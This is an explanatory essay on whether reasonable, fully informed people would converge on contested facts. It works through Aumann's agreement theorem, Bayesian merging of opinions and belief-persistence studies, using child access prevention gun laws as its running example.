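# Would Reasonable, Fully Informed People Agree on the Facts of Contested Social Issues?

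## What does it mean to say people would converge on the facts?

Public arguments about guns, immigration, crime and climate mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Many people hope that the factual disagreements, at least, would shrink if everyone had the same information and discussed it openly. Philosophers have defended forms of this idea since the nineteenth century. More recently, mathematicians and economists have proved theorems about it, and psychologists and political scientists have tested it on citizens and experts. Whether the idea is right depends a good deal on which form of it is meant.

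### One gun law, several disagreements

Child access prevention laws make gun owners legally responsible when a child gets a gun they failed to store securely. By January 2025, 35 American states and the District of Columbia had some version of these laws. Do they reduce deaths?

MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, re-examined a published estimate that the laws cut adolescent gun suicides by 13%. The original study also found a 9% fall in adolescent suicides without guns, which is odd, because a law about storing guns ought to have little effect on those. Something else about the states with these laws may have been reducing suicide. If it lowered gun suicides by the same proportion, the laws account for a cut of only about 5%, with a margin of error from a 15% cut to a 7% rise. Using adult gun suicides as the comparison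 gave a cut of 8%, again with a margin of error that included no effect. Meanwhile, the research organisation RAND rates the evidence that these laws reduce gun deaths among the young as "supportive", its highest rating, in the 2026 edition of its review, as We Are The Mighty reports.

All of these are factual claims about how things are or what a policy causes, and evidence could in principle support or refute them. But people also disagree about what matters, such as how heavily a teenager's safety should count against an owner's wish to keep a loaded gun within reach at night, or whether a parent whose child has just died deserves prosecution. The answers to these questions are value judgements, claims about what is good, fair or worth pursuing, and suicide statistics can't settle them.

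A policy preference, such as wanting the state to pass or reject the law, usually draws on both. Two people can agree that the law would cut deaths by 5% and vote opposite ways because only one thinks the cut is worth the intrusion. Someone can also back the law while expecting no effect on deaths, because she thinks careless storage deserves a penalty.

The philosopher Michael Fuerstein (2014) gives a similar example in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*. If someone opposes the death penalty because she thinks it doesn't deter crime, her critics can check the studies she relies on, but if her reason is that it violates human dignity, they have to argue moral philosophy with her. Fuerstein thinks there are better and worse answers to the dignity question too, but a thesis about convergence on facts covers only deterrence. Research can examine how much of a real dispute is factual.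 Smart, Morral and Schell (2021), in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, asked experts in two opposing camps, who disagreed even about whether some laws raise or lower homicide.

### The thesis and its conditions

The thesis is that reasonable people who have full information bearing on a disputed factual claim and have discussed it openly would give that claim nearly the same probability. The word "nearly" matters because two people can agree that child access laws save lives and still be far apart on how many. The studies in RAND's 2024 review estimate that these laws reduce youth gun suicide by anywhere from 10% to 76%. A more modest thesis is that people's beliefs would converge, meaning that they would end up closer together than they started.

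Full information has to mean something like all the evidence anyone has now, including criticisms, in a form each person can follow. If it meant knowing the answer, the thesis would amount to saying that people who all know the truth agree about it. Even this standard is demanding, since a fully informed person has to have seen the 13% estimate and also understand why the 9% is a problem for it. The available evidence may still not settle a question. RAND (2026), whose review now covers 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy, warns that many areas still lack rigorous research. Fully informed people might all be uncertain about those questions, which would count as agreement, but they might instead fall back on private hunches and fail to agree.

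Gutmann and Thompson (2004) argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that open deliberation requires people to give one another reasons, in public and in terms the others can understand, and to treat any conclusion as open to later challenge. They think it works better when participants are well informed, have roughly equal resources and take their opponents' views seriously. On technical matters, they let citizens rely on experts, as long as the experts explain the basis of their conclusions and citizens have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good track record. These conditions matter a great deal in factual disputes because hardly anyone will rerun, say, an analysis of suicide data themselves, so agreeing on the facts depends in good part on agreeing on whom to believe.

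"Reasonable" is the hardest of the three conditions to define. A usable definition describes how a person handles evidence, regardless of what she concludes. A reasonable person notices when evidence counts against her view, holds welcome and unwelcome studies to the same standard, and drops an argument when someone shows her the error in it.

The claim that reasonable people would agree becomes circular if agreeing is part of what makes someone reasonable. Suppose ten people study the evidence on child access laws and nine decide that the laws save lives. If we call the tenth unreasonable only because he disagrees, the claim is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. One way to avoid this is to ask whether an outsider could judge a person's reasonableness before learning what that person concluded. Fuerstein's account of standards of evidence fits this test, because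 he holds that believing you have met such a standard is not enough to have met it.

A definition of "reasonable" can also be too weak. If it only means "doesn't contradict herself", the thesis is almost certainly false, because a person can be consistent and still be certain from the outset that gun laws never work.

### Three versions of the thesis

Even with these terms fixed, someone who says "we'd agree if we all had the facts" could mean quite different things.

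In the ideal-reasoner version of the claim, flawless reasoners with the same information *must* agree. Whether this is true is a question for proof, and the best-known result is a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann.

On the good-conditions version, ordinary people would agree if they had balanced information, enough time and a fair discussion. Researchers can test this by arranging such conditions and measuring beliefs before and after.

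The everyday version of the claim is that people would agree on the facts if better information reached them through the news sources, friends and political parties they already have.

Some of these versions can be true while others are false, in most combinations. If correcting false claims online changed nobody's mind, that would count against the everyday version but hardly affect the other two. We can't predict what happens in a town hall from a proof about flawless reasoners. Agreement in a well-run meeting wouldn't establish the ideal-reasoner version, since the participants may have agreed out of politeness. People tend to switch between the versions in conversation, defending the everyday one with arguments that at best support the ideal one.

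### Where the idea comes from

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for open discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience together. Experience alone is not enough, in his view, because "very few facts are able to tell their own story", so people have to argue about what the facts mean. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved.

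Mill conceded, though, that even the freest discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when it comes from an opponent. He thought the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". This makes his argument harder to apply to gun policy, where the loudest participants are not bystanders. He also thought that rival opinions often each contain part of the truth, in which case both sides would have to change their views to reach agreement.

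The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), modeled convergence on science. Investigators measure the speed of light by different methods, one using the transits of Venus and another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results differ at first, then move closer together as each investigator improves the method. Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". This comes close to making convergence on the truth true by definition, but it isn't empty, because Peirce also explained why investigators converge. He thought a force outside themselves carries them to the same conclusion whatever they wished at the start. But he didn't say how long this would take, and he allowed that human perversity might postpone agreement indefinitely. His account is little help in a dispute over a gun law, because investigation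 pushed far enough might include experiments that no state will ever run.

A century later, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) considered agreement in public debate rather than in the laboratory. *Communicative Ethics* describes a discussion in which participants hear every relevant contribution and are persuaded only by "the unforced force of the better argument." For Habermas, rational agreement on a factual claim is only evidence that it is true, because even a very well justified claim can be untrue. Agreement on a moral norm, by contrast, he thought helps to make the norm valid.

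In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the American philosopher Joshua Cohen based his account of democracy on a related ideal, "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Peter, *Deliberative Democracy*). Cohen and Habermas were both mainly asking what makes political decisions legitimate, and, as Fuerstein points out, neither expected full agreement among actual citizens. Cohen later wrote that his model and Habermas's both assume away inequalities of power (quoted in a reader's comment on Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, 2009). Gutmann and Thompson go further, saying deliberative democrats don't expect that deliberation will usually produce agreement.

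So the earlier philosophers support the ideal-reasoner version most, though Mill is perhaps closer to the good-conditions one. The everyday version is hard to find in any of them.

### Agreeing, being right, and talking about the same thing

Convergence means that people's differences narrow, and people can converge on something false. Fuerstein separates two reasons for wanting agreement. Drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use, and either side will do. Agreement on a scientific question is worth having only because it suggests that the evidence led people there. If scientists had trimmed their claims to present a united front, an outsider would learn very little from their agreement. Fuerstein writes that "sameness of belief has no intrinsic bearing on truth". Mill thought that settling on an opinion is as dangerous when the opinion is false as it is healthy when the opinion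 is true, and even Peirce could imagine everyone accepting an arbitrary proposition for as long as humanity lasted. An experiment that finds people's views converging therefore does not establish whether they moved towards the better-supported answer.

People can also disagree about what they are arguing about. For example, RAND notes that researchers who define "mass shooting" differently get inconsistent estimates of how common mass shootings are and whether they are increasing. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer use "meta-consensus" to mean agreement on the nature of the issue, including which beliefs and values are relevant to it.

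The same thing can happen with child access laws. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that these laws cut firearm deaths by 6%. That may seem to contradict the 13% figure, but the 6% is for all firearm deaths and the 13% is for adolescent gun suicides. Clearing this up ends a dispute without changing anyone's belief about what the laws do. Conversely, two people who seem to agree because they both "support the evidence on gun safety" may find that they had different evidence in mind.

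### How evidence moves two people

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a standard for how far a piece of evidence should move someone. It needs a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before taking in the evidence, and it produces a posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Say someone starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) that a law reduces deaths, then reads a study whose result is three times as likely if the law reduces deaths as if it doesn't. Her odds become 3 to 1, or 75%.

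After the same study, a sceptic who starts at 20% should be at 43%, and a believer who starts at 80% should be at 92%. After three independent studies of that strength, they should be at 87% and 99%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 12. In this hopeful case, shared evidence gradually brings together people who started far apart.

But it assumes that both of them read each study the same way. Someone who takes the 13% estimate at face value may well give it a ratio of 3. Someone bothered by the 9% fall in suicides without guns may think the same estimate about equally likely whether or not the law works, which is a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If both began at 50%, the first is now at 75% and the second is still at 50%, though neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. Correct arithmetic doesn't show that both are reasonable, but the philosopher John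 Rawls's "burdens of judgement", his list of ordinary reasons why careful people disagree, suggests that they can be.

This is a mild case of belief polarization, in which people's beliefs move further apart after they see the same evidence. If the doubter's ratio had been below 1, the two would have moved in opposite directions.

Group polarization occurs when discussion makes a like-minded group more extreme. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on the side effects of group discussion, distinguishes it from members converging on the same attitude, but the two can happen together. Suppose gun-control supporters are between 60% and 80% confident in a law before a group discussion and between 88% and 92% confident after it. They have converged with one another while moving away from everyone outside the group who doubts the law.

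Affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties, can exist without any disagreement about facts. Two partisans could assign the child access claim the same probability and still loathe each other. Affective polarization affects factual agreement mainly through trust, because a person who can't check the suicide analysis herself is unlikely to accept it from a side she despises.

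## Must ideal reasoners agree once they share their opinions?

A mathematical proof supports the ideal-reasoner version of the thesis. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) showed that two people who start from the same prior can't knowingly give the same claim different probabilities. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and don't show it to each other, as long as each learns the other's opinion, in a rather strong sense of "learn". Aumann thought the mathematics trivial, and most of the later argument has been about his assumptions.

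### What the theorem assumes

Suppose Alice and Bob are each estimating the probability that a child access law reduces deaths. Four things have to be true of them.

They need a common prior, meaning they would give every claim the same probability if they had the same information, and they both have to update that prior by Bayes' rule. Each person's information has to be true and has to sort the possible states of the world into groups, so that Alice always knows which group the true state belongs to but can't tell apart the states within it. For instance, if she has read only one study, she can tell worlds where it found an effect from worlds where it found none, but she can't distinguish between worlds where it found the same result.

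Finally, their posteriors have to be common knowledge. This means that Alice knows Bob's figure, Bob knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows that, and so on without end. Aumann thought an ordinary conversation could achieve this, because if two people tell each other their figures and trust each other, the figures become common knowledge.

Two people who know each other's probabilities won't necessarily agree, as Aumann showed with an example that has four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. Suppose an event happens in w and z. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {w, x} or {y, z}, and Bob can tell only whether it is z. If the true state is w, Alice gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's probability. But Bob can't rule out y, and in y Alice would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. So he doesn't know that she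 knows his probability, and the disagreement can last.

The disagreement ends if Alice and Bob tell each other their probabilities. When Bob says "1/3", Alice can rule out z. If the state were y, she would now be sure that the event hadn't happened. So when she says "1/2", Bob can rule out y as well and move to 1/2 himself.

### The proof

The short proof starts with the states Alice thinks possible, adds those she thinks Bob might think possible, then those she thinks Bob might think she thinks possible, and so on until there are no new states to add. The resulting set, S, can be divided into whole groups of Alice's, and also into whole groups of Bob's.

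If Alice's figure, q, is common knowledge, it has to be q in every one of her groups inside S, because otherwise someone along the chain would be unsure of it. And if the event has probability q in every group that makes up S, it has probability q in S as a whole. The same reasoning applies to Bob's figure, r. So

P(event given S) = q and P(event given S) = r.

Because they share a prior, P(event given S) is a single number, and q must equal r.

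School districts and police districts work the same way. If 30% of adults own a gun in every school district of a county, then 30% of the county's adults own one. If the county's police districts also all share a single rate, that rate must be 30% too, even though the boundaries are different.

The common prior matters only at the last step. If Alice and Bob had different priors, they would average over the same set with different weights, so their averages could differ.

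### Reaching agreement by trading numbers

Aumann illustrated how people might reach agreement with a coin of unknown bias. Alice and Bob each toss it once in private. Alice gets heads and Bob gets tails. If they began by thinking every bias equally likely, Alice now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and Bob puts it at 1/3. When they share these figures, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement is harder to reach if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Alice's 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four, so Bob can't tell how much weight to give it, and they have to keep exchanging revised figures.

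Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this back-and-forth always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) explains why in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students. Whenever an announcement is news to someone, it splits a group of states that person previously couldn't tell apart. Ideal reasoners never forget, so the groups never rejoin, and a finite set of states can be split only a finite number of times.

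An example with nine equally likely states (1 to 9) shows how much a person can learn from someone else's stated probability alone. Alice knows only whether the true state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Bob knows only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each knows how the other's states are grouped. The true state is 1, and they want the probability of an event that happens only in states 3 and 4.

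Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3. She would also have said 1/3 in {4, 5, 6}, but 0 in {7, 8, 9}, so Bob can rule out 7, 8 and 9. He learns nothing new from this, because he already knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and he says 1/2.

Bob would have said 0 in either of his other groups, so Alice can rule out every state above 4. She had already ruled those out, so she repeats 1/3. Hearing this changes Bob's mind. If the state had been 4, Alice would have started with {4, 5, 6}, used Bob's answer to rule out 5 and 6, and become certain that the event had happened. Since she repeated 1/3 instead, Bob can rule out 4. That leaves him with 1, 2 and 3, and he moves to 1/3.

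Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of steps, one can construct a case in which two people each repeat their own conflicting figure until the last step and then suddenly agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation. The one exception is that if either person claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, two people each say 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4.

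So an outsider can't show that two people are irrational from a transcript of one argument. This makes it hard to use the theorem to test whether any particular person is rational.

### How much talk, and how exact the assumptions must be

Aaronson showed in 2005 that ideal reasoners reach approximate agreement much sooner than exact agreement, which takes a finite but possibly very large number of messages. According to the summary in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically* (Taylor and Bosworth 2020), two ideal reasoners' opinions will very probably be within ε of each other after around 1/ε² messages, no matter how much either of them knows. Getting within 10 percentage points therefore takes about a hundred messages.

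According to the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), after two ideal reasoners exchange about a thousand bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question, they have less than a 10% chance of still being more than 10 points apart. After about a million bits, they have less than a 1% chance of being more than one point apart. A thousand bits is roughly a 125-character text message, and a million is perhaps 20,000 words, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain why gun researchers still disagree. These counts leave out the work of figuring out what each message implies, which took some thought even with nine states.

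The theorem's assumptions can also be loosened. Cowen and Hanson cite a 1989 result by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, who replaced common knowledge with common belief, so that Alice and Bob need only be confident, at every level, of what they previously had to know. The more confident they are, the less they can disagree. They also don't need to know each other's exact figures. If it is common knowledge that Alice's figure is at least as high as Bob's, the two figures must be equal, because both have the same average over S.

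Nearly common priors work similarly, as Aumann's proof shows. If Alice's and Bob's priors for every state are within a factor of 1.05 of each other, their final odds can differ by a factor of at most 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10. So if one of them ends at 50%, the other can't be above about 52%. But the priors have to be this close for every state, including the improbable ones. Two people whose priors look alike overall can still end up with very different opinions if they disagree about some rare situation and then find themselves in it.

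### Are ordinary disagreements dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson take this robust agreement among ideal reasoners to imply that most disagreements between real people are not honest, although most people think their own are. They call a disagreement honest if the two sides respect each other's relevant abilities and take each other's stated opinions as sincere best estimates of the truth.

One of their reasons is that real arguments are predictable. In an ideal exchange, someone who has heard only the announcements can't predict which way the next opinion will lean. In the nine-state example, after Alice's first "1/3", an eavesdropper knows that the state is between 1 and 6. Bob will say 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, which averages to exactly 1/3. But when two friends argue about politics, and one gives a liberal opinion and the other answers with a more conservative one,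 everyone can predict, as Aaronson points out, that the first friend's next opinion will still be the more liberal. By the 2023 theorem, any one such conversation could be rational, but ideal reasoners wouldn't produce the same pattern in conversation after conversation.

Cowen and Hanson argue that differences in ability don't justify disagreement. Suppose John and Mary see a car speed away and disagree about its age. If Mary has better eyesight, both of them should give her impression more weight. If they disagree about whose eyesight is better, that is another factual question, and they should pool what they know about it too.

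They conclude that the disagreements must come from different priors, specifically from each person's tendency to think that they reason better than others. People could easily be born with this tendency, though they can't be born with detailed opinions about every topic they will later argue over. One survey they cite found that 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If everyone has this tendency, and chance influences such as mood or the way someone first heard of an issue push people in different directions, new disagreements will keep arising.

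Cowen and Hanson base the charge of dishonesty on how people judge others. People complain when a judge stays on a case in which he has an interest, or when a school administrator gives his own son a prize, so they evidently think it wrong to favour oneself without good evidence. If their own disagreements depend on favouring themselves in this way, they are breaking a rule they apply to everyone else. Cowen and Hanson think self-deception hides most of this from the people doing it, so they don't mean that people are lying.

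Cowen and Hanson roughly calculate that if one in ten thousand of two billion people were free of this fault, and everyone had a hundred conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other, about a thousand pairs should no longer have any dishonest disagreements. They know of no such pairs, apart from some cult-like relationships.

The argument is clever but less secure than the theorem. Its evidence about how people disagree consists mostly of what Cowen and Hanson call stylized facts, and they admit that some of these may be wrong. Also, someone who thinks her opponent has read the suicide studies carelessly may have grounds for it. If she does, she isn't favouring herself without evidence, even if she is mistaken.

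### Why should two people share a prior?

Cowen and Hanson concede that the theorem fails if rational people can have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they can't, because people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noticed that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other do "disagree heartily". He didn't think this disagreement settled the matter, since such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

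At the other extreme, some theorists treat a prior rather like a taste, which nobody can criticise. This view easily explains disagreement, but it has the serious drawback of making almost any belief acceptable on most disputed topics, because the evidence there doesn't force a single answer. Most people want some limits on priors, but they disagree about whether those limits allow more than one.

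Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to derive a common prior from the more modest demand that a person's prior fit her beliefs about where it came from. He imagines that everyone also has a "pre-prior", which describes what she would believe if she didn't yet know which priors she and other people would get. He requires her actual prior to match what she would believe if she started with the pre-prior and then learned who got which prior.

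Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first astronomer's prior gives this a 70% chance and the second's gives it 30%. By Hanson's condition, the first astronomer must think that the universe has a 70% chance of being infinite if the priors are assigned this way, but only a 30% chance if they are swapped. But she presumably thinks that priors come from genes and upbringing, which have nothing to do with the size of the universe, so the two percentages should be the same. She must either make them equal or claim that her prior is somehow related to the size of the universe in a way that her colleague's isn't.

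The questionable step is the 30%, because it isn't clear why she should defer to a prior that she doesn't have. She could say that the chance is 70% either way and that, if nature had given her the other prior, she would have been wrong. Hanson would reply that she has no basis for thinking the process that produced her prior was the more reliable one. She might answer that she can only judge a story about her prior's origins by using that prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay on the argument, calls it "not clearly right" but worth careful thought, which seems fair. The argument gives people a reason to be suspicious of opinions that they wouldn't hold if they'd had different parents, but it doesn't quite prove that rational people must share a prior.

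### Sharing a prior and still disagreeing

Even a common prior may not be enough, because Aumann's proof depends on assumptions that his one-sentence statement of the theorem leaves out. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2015) shows that two people can share a prior, update it correctly, learn only truths and know what they know, and still disagree unless all of this is common knowledge between them, including which prior they share.

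One of his examples has six states, like the rolls of a die. Two people, Evens and Odds, want the probability that the roll is even. Evens learns whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, so she always says 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). If he thinks the die is fair, he should say 1/3 when the roll is low and 2/3 when it is high. But suppose that whenever the roll is high, Odds has a strange prior that makes 5 four times as likely as any other number. Then he says 1/3 for high rolls too.

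The actual roll is 1. Both think the die is fair and reason perfectly. Yet Odds can't rule out a 3, and if the roll were 3, Evens would have to consider that it might be 4 and that Odds might have the strange prior. Odds's uncertainty about what Evens might doubt is enough to block agreement. Each would have given the same figure for any roll, so neither learns anything from the other, and they stay at 1/2 and 1/3 permanently.

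Another of Lederman's examples is closer to politics. One person, Yes, is certain of a claim that is in fact true. A second person, Maybe, is unsure, and thinks Yes would have been just as certain if the claim were false. This situation is familiar from arguments about gun laws. Yes's confidence gives Maybe no reason to change position, so they can disagree openly forever, although neither believes anything false.

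Lederman's examples are consistent with the finding that small doubts leave only small disagreements, because the doubts in them are large. Two colleagues who have checked each other's work for years may come close to meeting Aumann's conditions, but two strangers from opposing parties who each think the other would say the same thing whatever the evidence are far from meeting them. The examples also weaken Cowen and Hanson's case, because lasting disagreement could come from doubts about how the other person reasons even if nobody has a self-favouring prior.

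### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The theorem doesn't guarantee that people who agree are right. In the nine-state example, Alice and Bob would have had the same conversation if the true state had been 3. The event would then have happened, and Bob would have moved away from the truth by lowering his probability from 1/2 to 1/3. He can expect to do better on average by listening to Alice, but not every time.

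People can also agree without using everything they know between them. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one toss of a different fair coin, and they want the probability that the two coins match. Alice says 1/2 whatever she saw, and so does Bob. They agree immediately, and it is common knowledge that they agree. If they had told each other "heads" or "tails" instead, they would have known for certain whether the coins matched.

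Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With almost any choice of probabilities, ideal reasoners who exchange only their probabilities reach the same conclusion as if they had pooled their evidence. If both coins came up heads 51% of the time, for instance, Alice would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails. Bob could tell which she had seen, but only because ideal reasoners state their probabilities exactly. Two real people would each say "about fifty-fifty", and neither would learn what the other had seen. People therefore have good reason to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

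A common prior can also be a bad one. If Alice and Bob both start out 99% sure that a law does nothing, and three independent studies then each favour the law by three to one, they will both think there is about a 21% chance that it works. They will therefore agree that the law probably doesn't work, even if it does.

### From facts to policy

The political scientists Brad Taylor and William Bosworth extend the theorem beyond facts. They consider ideal reasoners who are also liberals in John Rawls's sense, meaning that they justify public policies only by reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. An ideal reasoner gives no extra weight to evidence just because she found it, and Taylor and Bosworth argue that a good liberal likewise gives no extra weight in public argument to a value just because it is hers. If everyone is like this, and this is common knowledge, they can't disagree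 about which policy is best justified given everyone's interests and values.

Ideal reasoners can still want different things. A manufacturer may privately prefer a tariff that hurts consumers, and a libertarian and a socialist can keep their own moral views. But on this account, they must agree on what would be a fair compromise.

The extension is less secure than the original. Suppose six people mildly favour a law and four strongly oppose it. One impartial person might count the people on each side and another might weigh how strongly each person feels, and they would reach opposite conclusions without either favouring themselves. Impartiality alone doesn't determine which method to use, and nothing equivalent to a shared prior settles the choice. Taylor and Bosworth acknowledge that a reader might take their conclusion as a reason to reject the kind of impartiality that leads to it.

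They are more persuasive about why real disagreements last. Partisans may be fairly good reasoners who don't trust the other side to reason well. In that case, people would converge within each party but not across parties.

### Why people keep beliefs they know are controversial

Psychologists have asked people how they keep a belief that they know millions of others reject. In the two experiments in *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, each with about 350 participants, roughly 85% did not question their views when asked to reflect on the disagreement. Oktar and Lombrozo (2025), in *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy*, then studied 1,250 Americans and 96 issues in science, politics, morality and religion. Most people kept their beliefs even after learning that they had vastly underestimated how many others disagreed.

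Oktar and Lombrozo describe four reasons people keep their beliefs when others disagree. They may think that those who disagree are more ignorant, biased or unintelligent. They may think that the question is subjective or that nobody can know the answer. They may expect changing their minds to harm them socially or personally. Or they may not put in the mental effort to update. Together, these explanations predicted who would keep their beliefs.

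Aumann's theorem fails to apply for a different reason in each of the four explanations. Someone who thinks her opponents are biased doesn't accept that they are rational, and someone who thinks the question is subjective doesn't accept that there is a fact to agree on. A person who fears losing friends has aims besides the truth, and a person who makes no effort isn't updating her beliefs at all. The first explanation is the hardest to assess because the other side sometimes really is less informed.

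The explanations also vary between groups. In *Ideological Differences in Paths to Persistence*, an experiment with 2,000 Americans and 12 controversies, liberals and conservatives kept their beliefs at similar rates, but conservatives relied more heavily on the idea that a question was subjective or unknowable.

These studies test the theorem only loosely. Many of the 96 issues were moral or religious, and people can keep a belief while becoming less sure of it. A poll is also a poor substitute for a conversation, since someone who learns that millions disagree with her doesn't learn whether they have evidence she lacks.

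## Can reasonable people see the same evidence and still disagree?

Aumann's ideal reasoners share a prior but have different evidence. In public disputes, people often start with different opinions and then read the same studies. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two such people's opinions will converge if they keep receiving the same evidence and neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible. Later work has found many ways this can fail, most of which involve disagreement about what the evidence means.

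### When shared evidence brings people together

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, describes a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic begins as if she had already seen one head in nine tosses, so she gives the first toss an 11% chance of heads. The optimist begins as if he had seen eight heads in nine, so he gives it 89%. After the 600 tosses, her estimate is 63.5% and his is 64.7%. Their estimates are close because the real tosses far outnumber the nine imaginary ones each of them started with.

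Blackwell and Dubins used a stricter measure of disagreement, the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any claim about the future. In the simulation, this gap falls from 99 percentage points to 23. The sceptic and the optimist nearly agree about the next toss but still differ about, for example, whether the coin will land heads more than 64% of the time in the long run. That gap would also disappear if the tosses continued forever.

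The theorem's condition has little to do with how far apart people start. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, points out that two people can meet it when one gives a claim a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%, but not when one gives it a millionth and the other gives it zero. Someone who is certain at the start that gun laws never work will stay certain whatever she reads. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the condition as "not too opinionated". *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that opinions essentially can't merge without it.

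Nielsen and Stewart argue that this condition, which sounds like a mild ban on dogmatism, is stricter than rationality requires. A person can give some probability to each of a few possibilities, but when there is a continuous range of them, such as every possible size of a law's effect, she has to give most of the exact values zero. Two careful people can then give zero to different values. Suppose Alice gives a 50% chance to the law having exactly no effect, while Bob spreads his probability smoothly over all sizes of effect, which gives "exactly none" a probability of zero. If the law really does nothing, endless data will make Alice nearly certain of that, but Bob will never believe it. This disagreement is fairly harmless, since Bob will come to think that the effect is tiny. But Nielsen and Stewart also prove that under a weaker condition than Blackwell and Dubins's, a rational person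 can only be sure that she and the other person will either agree in the end or polarize.

The theorem also concerns what happens in the limit, and nobody will ever have an endless supply of studies of one gun law.

### When people aren't sure what the evidence means

A published study can be harder to interpret than a coin toss. Evidence can change someone's opinion of its source as well as of the claim. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of a university president deciding on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress her and five would impress her more, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what the chair had told her.

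Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a very small doubt about the source can prevent agreement forever. In a version of their example, Alice initially gives a policy a one-third chance of working, and Bob gives it two thirds. They will read an endless series of reports, each favourable or unfavourable. Alice is almost sure that 70% of the reports point the right way, so she expects 70% to be favourable if the policy works and 30% if it doesn't. Bob is almost sure that the figure is 75%. Each allows a tiny chance that the reports are worthless.

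Suppose that 70% of the reports are favourable. Alice expected this figure if the policy works, so she becomes nearly certain that it does. Bob expected either 75% or 25%. After enough reports he can't explain the difference by chance, so he decides that the reports are worthless and goes back to his initial estimate of two thirds. If 75% had been favourable, Bob would have become nearly certain and Alice would have gone back to one third. Before reading the reports, each is therefore equally confident that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. The same would happen if their figures were much closer than 70% and 75%, as long as each person was even surer of their own figure.

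Both end up expecting 70% of future reports to be favourable, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires. Similarly, two people could agree exactly about what the next study of a gun law will find and still disagree about whether the law saves lives.

I suspect many economists would say this is less worrying for real disputes than it first appears, because the problem takes so long to arise.

If Bob gave the reports a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worthless, he would need to see well over a thousand reports before 70% looked too far from 75%. Until then, both of them would take the favourable majority as evidence for the policy, and their opinions would move closer together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this long middle period of near-agreement is a general feature of such cases. They also find that agreement can last if people consider big surprises about a source extremely improbable,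 as they would be under a bell curve, but not if people consider such surprises more likely.

Alice and Bob would agree if they knew how reliable the reports were. But measuring reliability requires cases where the right answer is already known. Researchers can create such cases by adding an effect of known size to simulated data and checking whether a statistical method recovers it. That tests the method, but it can't show whether a team chose the method because of the answer it produced.

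### One report, two opposite reactions

A single report can move people's beliefs in opposite directions if they disagree about its source. Suppose Alice and Bob both give a policy a 50% chance of working, and the ministry that runs it publishes a favourable evaluation. Alice trusts the ministry's researchers. She thinks they would publish such a report with probability 80% if the policy worked and 20% if it didn't, which makes the report four times as likely if the policy works. Bob thinks the ministry advertises its failures as successes and rarely evaluates policies that are plainly working. He puts the probabilities at 30% and 60%, so he considers the report half as likely if the policy works.

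Alice and Bob both start at even odds. By Bayes' rule, the report moves Alice to 4 to 1, or 80%, and Bob to 1 to 2, or 33%. A second report of the same kind would move Alice to 94% and Bob to 20% if neither changed their mind about the ministry.

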